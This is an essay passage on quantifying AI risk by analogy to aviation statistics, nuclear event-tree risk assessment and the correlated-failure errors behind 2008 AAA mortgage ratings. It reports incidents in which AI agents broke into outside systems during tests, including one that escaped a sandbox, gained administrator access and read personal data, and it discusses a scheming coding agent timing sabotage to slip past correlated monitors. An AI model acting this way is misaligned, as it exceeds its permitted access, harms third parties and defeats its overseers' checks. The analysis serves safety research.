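Suppose an AI developer wants to show that a model sabotages its user's work in no more than one task in a million. It needs 3 million independent test tasks without any sabotage. If one case occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million tasks. The last column of this table shows how many failures each rate would permit if people gave the model a billion tasks a day:

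| Highest failure rate | Tests needed with no failure | Failures permitted per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A developer that passed the 3-million-task test could truthfully advertise a sabotage rate below one in a million even if its model sabotaged up to 365,000 tasks a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the sabotage does.

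Three million short tests at 10 cents each would cost $300,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Long tasks with software tools, at $10 each, would cost $30 million. Making the tests independent is harder. Anthropic's Petri 2.0 uses 181 scenarios, and running them 3 million times would mostly measure the model's behaviour in those 181. If each scenario counts as one trial, a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 1.7% across similar scenarios. The tests also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

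Real use provides a much larger sample. At a billion tasks a day, a model would reach 3 billion in three days, so a developer with good monitoring could soon measure the rate of any failure that its monitors can recognise. This doesn't help the developer decide whether to release the model, because there is no record of real use at that point. It also doesn't help much with failures that need a rare opportunity, such as control of a power grid, because ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, give the model no chance to fail in that way.

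The count then restarts with each new model. The 787 took almost 14 years to reach 5 million flights, and its design stayed broadly the same, but Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 60 days after the one for Opus 5. Developers can cite the previous model's good record, as people could cite the 737NG's, but the 737 MAX crashed because of a system the NG didn't have. Developers may not know what has changed in a newly trained model, as with calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

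The record of the developer's process does carry over from one model to the next. If a company has released 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe, each release can count as a trial, which puts the upper limit on the chance that the next model will cause one at about 14%. That is weak assurance against something so serious, and it assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the last 20.

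### Incidents without a denominator

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered outsiders' computer systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test sessions and in July reported three cases. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that the search missed a set of sessions containing a fourth case.

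Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* describes that case, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to break into a practice computer and accidentally made it unreachable. The model tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test setup prevented it from stopping. It then found a way out to the internet and entered a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It used a password from a file to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

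Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases. This is the closest any developer has come to publishing a denominator, but it doesn't give a usable rate. Three cases in 141,006 sessions is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The first figure covers cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the model might have reached the internet, and the second includes a far wider range of transcripts. A better denominator would be the number of sessions in which a model had both a route to an outside system and a reason to use it, but Anthropic hasn't published that number.

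Other developers' disclosures have no denominator. According to *The Tireless Threat*, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, after evaluators gave a fictional target a domain name that belonged to a real company. OpenAI's agents reached non-public files in Australia's Medicare statistics database, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities three months after detecting the access. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company still has about 50 petabytes of data to review, which will take months. The number of known incidents will therefore probably rise even if OpenAI's agents cause no new ones.

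The numerator, the count of failures, is also less reliable for AI agents than for aviation. An airliner can't crash without someone noticing, and international rules oblige a government to investigate. IATA found that governments completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 as the rules require, but the crashes are still counted. When an AI agent fails, even the victims may not know about it. India's computer emergency team issued an advisory on 15 October about agents that had read Indian organisations' business records. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that none of the organisations had detected the access and that they learned of it from the AI companies.

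It would be a mistake to rank developers by the length of their lists. Four cases at Anthropic and three at Google could reflect differences in the models, the amount of testing or the effort made to find cases. In the airline data, Barnett and Wang found that major US airlines with more non-fatal accidents and incidents per flight in the early 1990s had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. The correlations were weak, from −0.10 to −0.34, but they don't support using minor incidents as a stand-in for fatal ones.

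The individual cases are still worth studying, as Concorde's burst tyres were. Two began with test environments that evaluators wrongly believed were closed, and developers can fix that without knowing how often it happens. To turn the list into a rate, developers would need to agree on what counts as an incident, search all their sessions for incidents, and publish how many sessions gave an agent access to outside systems. They already log much of this. An airline could not hide how many flights it made in a year, and a grader could reasonably refuse to rate an AI developer that would not disclose how many such sessions it ran.

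## Calculating risk from a model and setting a numerical goal (nuclear power)

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even a rare kind of crash leaves some record. The world has only about 440 power reactors, and large parts of a reactor core have melted in just three accidents. Engineers therefore estimate the risk of such accidents from smaller failures that happen often enough to measure, such as a pump that doesn't start.

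### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

This kind of calculation is called a probabilistic risk assessment. It begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and follows an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Engineers calculate each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its valves, motors and power supplies. They multiply the probabilities along each path through the tree, then add up the results for the paths that end in core damage, which means the fuel overheats and may melt.

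A hypothetical reactor has a cooling pipe that breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The fuel stays hot after the reactor shuts down, so two emergency pumps add water. Either pump is enough, and each fails 1 time in 100. When the water tank runs low, the plant has to collect and reuse the spilled water, and this recirculation fails 1 time in 10,000.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
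|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 10 million |
| A pump works but recirculation fails | 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Core damage by either route | | 1 in 5 million |

Multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 assumes that the pumps fail independently, but real pumps share designs, power supplies, maintenance crews and sometimes rooms. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around cables, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems.

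The simplest way to allow for such events is the beta factor, written β. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its twins. If *q* is one pump's chance of failure, the chance that both fail is about:

[(1 − β)*q*]² + β*q*

With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, separate failures contribute 0.000081 to the pair's probability of failure and shared causes contribute 0.001. The pair fails about 1 time in 925 instead of 1 in 10,000. The frequency of core damage rises from 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 850,000 per reactor-year, and shared causes account for 85% of the new frequency.

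The beta factor also changes what the owner should buy. If the pumps failed independently, adding a third would make total failure 100 times less likely. With a β of 0.1 for all three, it would make total failure only 7% less likely. Halving β, perhaps by replacing one of the two pumps with a different design, would cut the chance of total failure by 45%. β is hard to measure because joint failures are rare even when single ones are common, so engineers estimate it from the pooled records of many plants. Investors in pooled loans have a similar problem with default correlation.

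### How the method gained its standing

Until the 1970s, US regulators judged a reactor by whether it could withstand a list of assumed accidents with generous margins, and they didn't estimate how often something worse would happen. A team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen made that estimate for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. The study put the frequency of a core melt at about one per 20,000 reactor-years, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

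After critics attacked the study, the NRC had a group under the physicist Harold Lewis review it. In its 1978 report, the group endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

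Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The 1975 study had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. A single accident couldn't confirm a frequency of 1 in 20,000, but it was good evidence that the study had found the right weak points.

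### The safety goals of 1986

The accident also led the NRC to state how safe a reactor should be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the agency published in August 2025, follows the work from the first trial goals in 1980 to the final policy in 1986. The policy has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
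- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

With the death rates that the NRC uses, these limits come to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. Both are risks to an individual, so the limit is the same for a plant with 1,000 neighbours as for one with a million. In 1980, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, had proposed counting large accidents more heavily by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. Under that rule, one accident with 1,000 deaths would count about 2.5 times as much as a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each. The final numerical objectives have no such weighting.

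The objectives are hard to use directly, since an engineer would have to estimate the deaths that a release of radiation would cause among people nearby. The NRC therefore works with two simpler figures, one core damage event in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release in 100,000 reactor-years. A release is early if it happens before people nearby have had time to evacuate. If one core damage event in ten leads to a large early release, a plant that just meets the first figure also just meets the second.

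The NRC had trouble finding a substitute measure that matched the health objectives. The 1986 policy suggested a limit of one "large release" per million reactor-years, and the staff spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop work on it. The staff later chose 1 in 100,000 for large early releases by working backwards from existing risk assessments to the prompt-death objective. Anyone who sets a limit on minor AI misbehaviour as a substitute for measuring catastrophic risk would need a similar check, and would have much less to base it on.

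### How a goal guides decisions without being a limit

US law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC presumes that a plant provides it by complying with the regulations. A plant doesn't lose its licence for missing a safety goal. The Commission explained in 1990 that the uncertainties in the calculations were still too large for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards.

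The goals still affect what the NRC requires. When the staff consider ordering an improvement beyond what adequate protection requires, they estimate how much it would reduce the frequency of core damage. If the reduction is substantial, they compare the improvement's benefits with its cost. The owner of a plant whose estimated risk is above the working figures can still ask to change the plant's design or operation, but the NRC expects the change not to increase the risk.

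The goals have always left out some dangers. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. The final policy has no goal for contaminated land, and in 2013, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC chose to update its guidance on economic damage rather than explore a new goal. A plant can therefore meet every numerical goal even if an accident there could make a region uninhabitable.

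### Turning inspection findings into colours

The NRC also uses risk calculations to grade the faults that its inspectors find. For many faults in safety equipment, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted, and convert the result into a colour:

| Colour | Added chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| White | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
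| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose inspectors find that one of the invented reactor's two pumps was broken for a month, from a cause that couldn't have affected the other. That adds about 0.7 in a million to the chance of core damage, so the finding is green. If the pump had been broken for three months, the finding would be white. If both pumps had been broken, it would be yellow after one month and red after two. Each color stands for a range of probabilities, which makes it more informative than the words Moody's uses to define its letter ratings, though the probabilities come from a model.

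Other findings, such as faults in radiation protection for workers, get their colours from written rules instead of a calculation. A white finding about radiation protection doesn't imply the same added risk as a white finding about a pump, much as an A credit rating means different things for a city and a pool of loans.

In 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the programme were in the top performance category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The categories therefore help identify the few plants that need attention but hardly distinguish among the rest.

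### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations. In March 2026, the agency adopted a "leaner" inspection programme (NRC, 2026). Together with changes from the year before, the staff's proposal would cut annual inspection hours by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 (American Nuclear Society, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*). The NRC also changed the criteria for which faults inspectors record. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the agency expects inspectors to record fewer green findings, which are those of very low safety significance.

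NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (August 2026) also changes the colour rules for one set of radiation findings. A "substantial potential for overexposure" used to be a threshold for a colour above green, but it now counts only as a sign that a fault is more than minor.

There is a sensible argument for these changes, since inspectors' time is limited and NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says the cuts fall where decades of data show very low risk. But inspections produced much of that data, and fewer inspections will make a decline in safety harder to see. A drop in findings after 2026 also won't show that plants have become safer, because the NRC is inspecting less and recording less.

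The 1986 goals remain in place for existing plants. For new ones, the NRC finished an optional set of licensing rules, known as Part 53, in March 2026. Under the older rules, risk assessment mostly supplements fixed requirements. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that under Part 53 it is central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies, and that applicants propose their own overall measures of risk. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, objects in *Part 53* that the rule refers to the health objectives without making them binding and so never defines "safe enough". It expects most applicants to rely on established benchmarks anyway.

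Part 53 also drops the single-failure criterion, a traditional rule that a safety function must survive the failure of any one component. NRC's *Part 53* argues that a full risk evaluation, with layers of protection and monitoring, makes the rule unnecessary. In the invented reactor, the two pumps together fail about 1 time in 925, so a single pump with an estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be rated slightly safer. But the one-pump design is as safe only if that estimate is right, and a second pump would give some protection if it were wrong.

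The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports on a rule that would limit the advisory committee that drafted the first trial goals mainly to reviews required by law. The rule would also end the committee's right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

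### Comparing the calculations with the core melts

The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total. The three large accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. The observed rate depends on how to count Fukushima:

| | Count | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
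|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents (Fukushima as one) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% | 32% |
| Melted cores (Fukushima as three) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% | 5% |

The 1975 study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 looks optimistic but possible with three events and plainly wrong with five. The percentages assume independent events, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so three is the right count for testing a calculated frequency. Five is the right count for estimating how many cores will melt per reactor-year, since every melted core can release radiation. Many risk assessments modelled one reactor at a time and so ignored accidents that affect several at once, which is the same mistake as assuming that pumps fail independently.

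The total also depends on which accidents are counted. Small amounts of fuel melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including those accidents would double the total to six. Leaving out Chernobyl, whose design Western regulators would not have licensed, would cut it to two. The United States alone has had one large core melt in close to 5,000 reactor-years, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. That range is too wide to show whether American plants meet the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. But a claim of one core melt in a million reactor-years, applied to all the reactors that have ever operated, would have been badly wrong.

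### Whether the number can bear weight

John Downer, a sociologist, and M. V. Ramana, a physicist, argue in *Empires Built on Sand* (2021) that nobody can calculate the chance of a reactor catastrophe reliably enough for the way regulators use the result. An event tree includes only the accidents that analysts thought of, and it depends on assumptions about equipment and people that they can't fully test. Risk estimates for airliners have similar problems, but airliners fly so often that a bad estimate soon becomes obvious. A reactor design may never run long enough to expose one. Governments rely on these estimates when they decide where to build reactors and how thoroughly to prepare for an accident.

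Fukushima is a strong example for their side. The owner had designed the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the wave was more than twice as high. It flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment that several reactors needed. The owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of over 15 metres was possible. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear regulation before the accident. The people who draw the tree may therefore leave out a branch because of their interests, as well as because they failed to imagine it.

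Defenders reply that risk assessment is most useful for finding weak points and comparing designs. The NRC's advisory committee conceded in 1987 that the method has a "fundamental inability" to predict precise values of risk, but thought regulators would make more consistent decisions with it than without it. The invented reactor shows why this is reasonable. If the pipe breaks ten times as often as the engineers assumed, their estimate of core damage frequency is ten times too low, but shared pump failures still make up 85% of the total and remain the first thing to fix. Comparisons are therefore more reliable than totals, although an error in β would change this ranking and an omitted tsunami could too.

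The defence is convincing for the NRC's traditional practice, which added calculations to a base of fixed requirements, but weaker for Part 53, where the calculations help to justify removing one of those requirements.

### Building an event tree for AI

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a paper mainly from the research group SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues propose adapting event trees and similar tools to AI. They say a risk model needs scenarios that trace each step from the source of danger to the harm, and estimates of how likely and severe each scenario is. They find that most published estimates only measure what an AI model can do. A model's score on a hacking test could fill in one branch of an event tree, but the risk also depends on how many attackers try, which targets they choose and how much damage follows. Most published scenarios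 cover only one type of danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the estimates tend to neglect dependence between events.

That neglect could lead to a large underestimate of risk. Suppose a coding agent attempts sabotage in 1 task in a million, and two monitoring programs check its work, each missing 1 attempt in 100. If the monitors fail independently and the agent does a billion tasks a day, one act of sabotage gets past both every ten days on average. If both monitors are built on the same underlying model and β is 0.5, about five get past them every day.

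Researchers have begun to estimate some of these branches. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and others, models how often a weaker AI system can successfully oversee a stronger one. For one fixed gap in ability, the estimated success rate ranged from about 9% to 52% across four games that stood in for oversight. The spread suggests that an estimate from one setting shouldn't be used in an event tree for another.

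Several inputs to the reactor's tree have no reliable AI counterpart yet:

- **The frequency of the initiating event.** Engineers have decades of records on pipes, but serious attempts at sabotage by an AI model may be too rare to measure.
- **Failure rates that don't depend on the initiating event.** A pipe doesn't wait to break until the pumps are under repair. A misaligned model might choose its moment, and the monitors' average failure rate would then be the wrong number to multiply by. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals for lack of a way to measure it, and a scheming model would be closer to a saboteur than to a pipe.
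- **The beta factor for safeguards.** No shared record exists of AI safeguards failing together. This gap is the easiest to close, because a developer can plant the same test attacks in front of two monitors and count how many both miss.
- **The path from failure to harm.** Reactor engineers can model how radiation spreads and estimate the deaths it causes. Touzet and colleagues list validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk among the work still to do.
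- **A list of what can go wrong.** A reactor has a blueprint, which is a good start even though it doesn't include the sea. Training produces an AI model's internal structure, and developers can't read off from it how the model might fail.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to build risk models, have independent experts audit them, and compare the results with thresholds that policymakers set in advance. Making a licence depend on that comparison would go further than the NRC did in 1990, when it had much better data and still refused to make its objectives licensing standards. A numerical threshold for AI would be more defensible as a benchmark for comparing safeguards, alongside fixed requirements that don't depend on the risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues also want a mix of calculated and fixed requirements, but they warn that nobody can yet give firm guarantees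 about how current AI models will behave.

The nuclear goals would also be a poor source for the number in an AI threshold. A risk to each American of 1 in 2 million a year could mean about 170 deaths every year, or a 1 in 2 million yearly chance that everyone in the country dies. These outcomes are equal under the prompt-death objective, just as the two dams were equal in expected deaths. An AI threshold would need a separate limit for the largest disasters, or a weighting like the one the advisory committee proposed in 1980.

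The NRC's trial period is easier to copy. The NRC tested its draft goals for two years before adopting the final ones, partly by checking whether the draft goals would have changed earlier regulatory decisions. An AI regulator could apply a draft threshold to models already released and see which releases it would have blocked.

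## Combining parts that can fail together (the AAA ratings of 2008)

A nuclear engineer who wrongly assumes that two pumps fail independently makes one reactor look safer than it is. Before 2008, credit rating agencies made a similar assumption when they graded claims on pools of home loans, and investors bought trillions of dollars of them.

A rating agency can rate an ordinary company by judging that company alone, but to rate a claim on a pool of loans, it also has to judge how many of the loans will default together. The agencies were confident that they could judge this. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that about 60% of structured products (claims on pools) worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

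### How risky loans become a safe claim

Coval and colleagues start with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. A bond pays $1 if it survives and nothing if it defaults. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches, each promising $1. The junior tranche bears the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do.

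If the bonds default independently, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing. If they always default together, its chance is 10%, and pooling has achieved nothing. For cases in between, let *p* be each bond's chance of default and *r* the default correlation. The chance that both default is:

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

| Default correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
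| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlation moves expected losses from the junior tranche to the senior one without changing the pool's total, so the two chances always add up to 20%. An agency could therefore be right about every bond's chance of default and still be badly wrong about the senior tranche.

Larger pools produce a larger share of safe claims. If three independent bonds each have a 10% chance of failure and are pooled into three equal tranches, the tranches have failure chances of 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than any of the bonds. Banks did this with pools of thousands of mortgages, and the resulting tranches are called mortgage bonds.

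Banks found the lower-rated mortgage bonds hard to sell, so they pooled them and cut the new pool into tranches too, creating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes how the agencies gave AAA ratings to most of each CDO, although the pools consisted largely of claims rated BBB or A. The agencies believed that if one mortgage bond went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

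### The Gaussian copula

The agencies needed a way to turn a belief like that into a number. The standard method, the Gaussian copula, gives each borrower a hidden score that stands for its financial health. The score mixes the state of the whole economy with the borrower's own luck:

*V* = √ρ *Y* + √(1 − ρ) *X*

*Y* represents the economy and is the same for every borrower. *X* represents a borrower's own luck. Both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two borrowers' scores is ρ. A borrower with a 5% chance of defaulting does so if its score is below −1.645, the cutoff for the lowest 5% of scores. A computer draws *Y* once and *X* for each borrower, counts the defaults, and repeats this thousands of times.

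Here is the share of borrowers that default in a large pool where each has a 5% chance:

| ρ | Average economy (*Y* = 0) | Severe downturn (*Y* = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 3.3% | 20% |

A downturn at least that severe has about a 1 in 44 chance of happening. Higher correlation makes most periods slightly better and bad ones far worse, so after a few good years, a highly correlated pool can seem safer than a less correlated one.

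ρ is not the default correlation in the two-bond example. When ρ is 0.20, two bonds with a 10% default risk both default 1.7% of the time, which is a default correlation of 0.08. The formula also assumes that rare failures seldom coincide. If one of those two bonds defaults, the other defaults too in 17% of cases. If each had a default risk of 1 in 1,000, the figure would be only 0.7%, with the same ρ.

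According to Wojtowicz's *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, S&P set ρ for American companies at 0.05 between industries and 0.15 within one. The agencies could base such figures on a long record of corporate defaults, but they had no comparable record for mortgage bonds. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the inquiry commission that the agency had no good model for the bonds' correlations and so "made them up", partly by asking its analysts how closely related they thought the bonds were.

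### Forty pools and a second round

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to test how much errors in the inputs matter. Each bond has a 5% chance of default over five years, which earns a BB+ rating, just below investment grade. Investors recover half their money from a bond that defaults. The correlation between bonds in the same pool is 0.20, and the pools are independent.

In each pool, the junior tranche bears losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle tranche bears losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche bears the rest. The researchers then combine the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divide it at the same points.

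| Tranche | Chance of any loss in five years | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| First round, junior | 97.52% | None |
| First round, middle | 2.07% | BBB− |
| First round, senior | Almost 0 | AAA |
| Second round, junior | 56.94% | C |
| Second round, middle | Almost 0 | AAA |
| Second round, senior | Almost 0 | AAA |

The second round turns a pool of claims rated BBB− into a product that is 94% AAA.

The study's "correlation" of 0.20 is probably the weight on *Y* itself, which is √ρ in the copula formula. That would make ρ 0.04, which fits the published figures. With ρ = 0.20, the formula gives the first-round middle tranche about a 9% chance of a loss, not 2%. The simulation therefore starts from a rather low correlation, close to S&P's figure for companies in different industries. The study's 0.40 and 0.60 likewise correspond to a ρ of about 0.16 and 0.36. This doesn't affect the comparison between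 the two rounds.

The researchers then changed one input at a time. This table leaves out the plus and minus signs:

| Tranche | Original rating | Default risk 7.5% | Default risk 10% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, senior | AAA | AAA | A | A | BBB |
| First round, middle | BBB | B | CCC | BB | B |
| Second round, middle | AAA | BBB | Off the scale | B | C |
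| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Raising the default risk from 5% to 7.5% would lower the bonds' own ratings by only a notch or two, but it would lower the second-round middle tranche from AAA to BBB−. At a default risk of 10%, that tranche would lose half its expected payoff. It would lose a quarter if the default risk stayed at 5% and the correlation rose to 0.60.

The first-round senior tranche is much sturdier than its ratings suggest. At a default risk of 10%, its rating falls to the A range, but its expected payoff drops by only 0.01%. The top grades cover such low default rates that a small loss, or a small chance of one, is enough for a tranche to lose its AAA rating.

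Wojtowicz finds the same pattern in a separate model, where each bond starts with a 10% risk of default over ten years and there is some correlation between pools. Doubling the default risk raises the first-round AAA tranche's chance of any loss from 0.36% to about 6%, but its expected loss is only 0.27%. The second-round AAA tranche's chance of any loss rises from 0.36% to 32%, and its expected loss rises to 7.6%.

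The second-round senior tranche keeps its AAA rating in all four tests because Coval and colleagues left the pools independent of each other. Real mortgage pools all depend on the same national economy. If the 40 simulated pools shared a single *Y*, the second-round middle tranche would have a 1% to 2% chance of a loss, which is in the BBB range. Every bond and every first-round tranche would be exactly as risky as before, so an analyst who checked the pools one at a time would miss the added risk.

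### Downgrades and losses

House prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country, and in July 2007 the agencies began mass downgrades. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, says Moody's and S&P cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage bonds and CDOs to junk. They cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage bonds (those backed by loans to people with poor credit) issued in 2006 and 2007.

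CDO ratings collapsed too. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, followed 916 CDOs. By July 2009, the agencies had downgraded 78.6% of the AAA tranches in CDOs built mainly from mortgage bonds and similar securities, compared with 30% in CDOs built from company loans.

Mortgage CDOs lost far more than mortgage bonds, although the downgrades make the two look about equally bad. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, 2018) found that privately issued American mortgage bonds originally rated AAA lost 2.3% on average through 2013, and that the subprime ones among them did particularly well. *Collateral Damage* (Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams, 2011) estimated that CDOs built from such securities would write off $420 billion of the $641 billion invested, or 65%. That figure covers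 all tranches, but most of the money was in AAA tranches, so they must have lost heavily too.

Ospina and Uhlig found that an investor who held a broad collection of AAA mortgage bonds to 2013 would have got nearly all the money back, which rules out the popular story that the bonds were worthless. The simulation suggests the same, since its first-round senior tranche barely loses value when the inputs are wrong. Government rescues and low interest rates probably helped actual bondholders, and an investor who had to sell in 2008 would have done far worse.

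But a loss of 2.3% is very large for AAA. According to Wojtowicz, Moody's allowed a AAA security an expected loss of 0.0055% over ten years. The actual loss was about 400 times that. Assuming the bonds lost money only in crashes as bad as this one, the rating would have been right only if such crashes happened about once every 4,000 years. So the AAA mortgage bonds were decent investments, but their rating was too high.

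### What went wrong with the ratings

Correlation is the most common explanation for the failure of the AAA ratings, and the inquiry commission supports it. The agencies expected good loans in one region to offset bad ones in another, but the mortgage bonds turned out to be highly correlated. Many of the pools also held loans from the same places and years.

Others blame the default rates the agencies assumed. Subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while the loans became riskier relative to the value of the houses and lenders checked the incomes of fewer borrowers. The agencies had few years of data on such loans, and house prices had risen through most of them. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch said its model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage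 each year, as they had for 50 years. If prices stayed flat for long, the model would start to break down. If they fell by 1% or 2% a year, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

These two explanations are hard to separate. In the copula, a 20% default rate could result from a 5% default risk, a ρ of 0.20 and a severe downturn, or from a 20% default risk and an average economy. We can't tell from one crash which is right, because every loan went through it. The house-price assumption fits both explanations, since falling prices make each borrower more likely to default and affect all borrowers at once. It is probably most accurate to say that the agencies underestimated how bad the common factor could get.

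Pooling the middle tranches again best explains why losses were so much larger in CDOs than in AAA mortgage bonds, though it can't have started the losses. Both depended on the same housing market, and often on the same loans. But the banks built the CDOs largely from tranches that would absorb losses before the AAA mortgage bonds did, and in a national downturn those tranches failed together.

Griffin and Tang offer a different explanation, that an agency didn't follow its own model. They had data from one of the three large agencies, including the share of each CDO that the agency's credit risk model would allow to be AAA. The actual AAA share was larger in 84% of cases, and on average by 12.1% of the whole product. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, it allowed 42.6% and the agency gave 69.4%. Insurance, the manager's experience and other plausible reasons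 didn't explain the extra AAA, and CDOs with more of it later had more downgrades.

Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007 only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met the agency's own AAA standard for default risk. Most met the standard for AA. They estimate that if the agency had applied its stated standards without additions, the tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

This is strong evidence that judgement made the ratings worse, but the additions made by judgement explain little of the collapse in mortgage CDOs. Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of their effect. In Griffin and Tang's sample, about 80% of a mortgage CDO was AAA, so the other 20% absorbed losses first. If the whole product lost 65%, the AAA part lost 45 of its 80 points, or 56%. Without a 12-point addition from judgement, the AAA part would have been 68% of the product and lost 33 points, or 48%.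 Following the model would have spared some investors, but the model's error was far larger than the error from the additions.

Computer errors explain even less. Moody's admitted in 2008 that it had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured products because of a bug. Coval and colleagues cite this among the agencies' mistakes, but Griffin and Tang note that the products were constant proportion debt obligations, a highly leveraged type outside their sample. They weren't the mortgage CDOs that caused most of the damage.

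The agencies' incentives may explain why nobody corrected these errors, since the banks that sold the products paid for the ratings and could run the agencies' software before requesting one. But an honest agency with the same short record would still have had trouble estimating the correlation. Coval and colleagues recommend treating the inputs as uncertain instead of using a single best guess, which would give far fewer tranches a AAA rating.

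### Stacking safeguards around an AI model

AI developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, use another model to monitor its output, and limit what it can access. A disaster that requires all of these safeguards to fail is like a loss on the senior tranche. Its probability is the product of the separate failure rates only if the safeguards fail independently.

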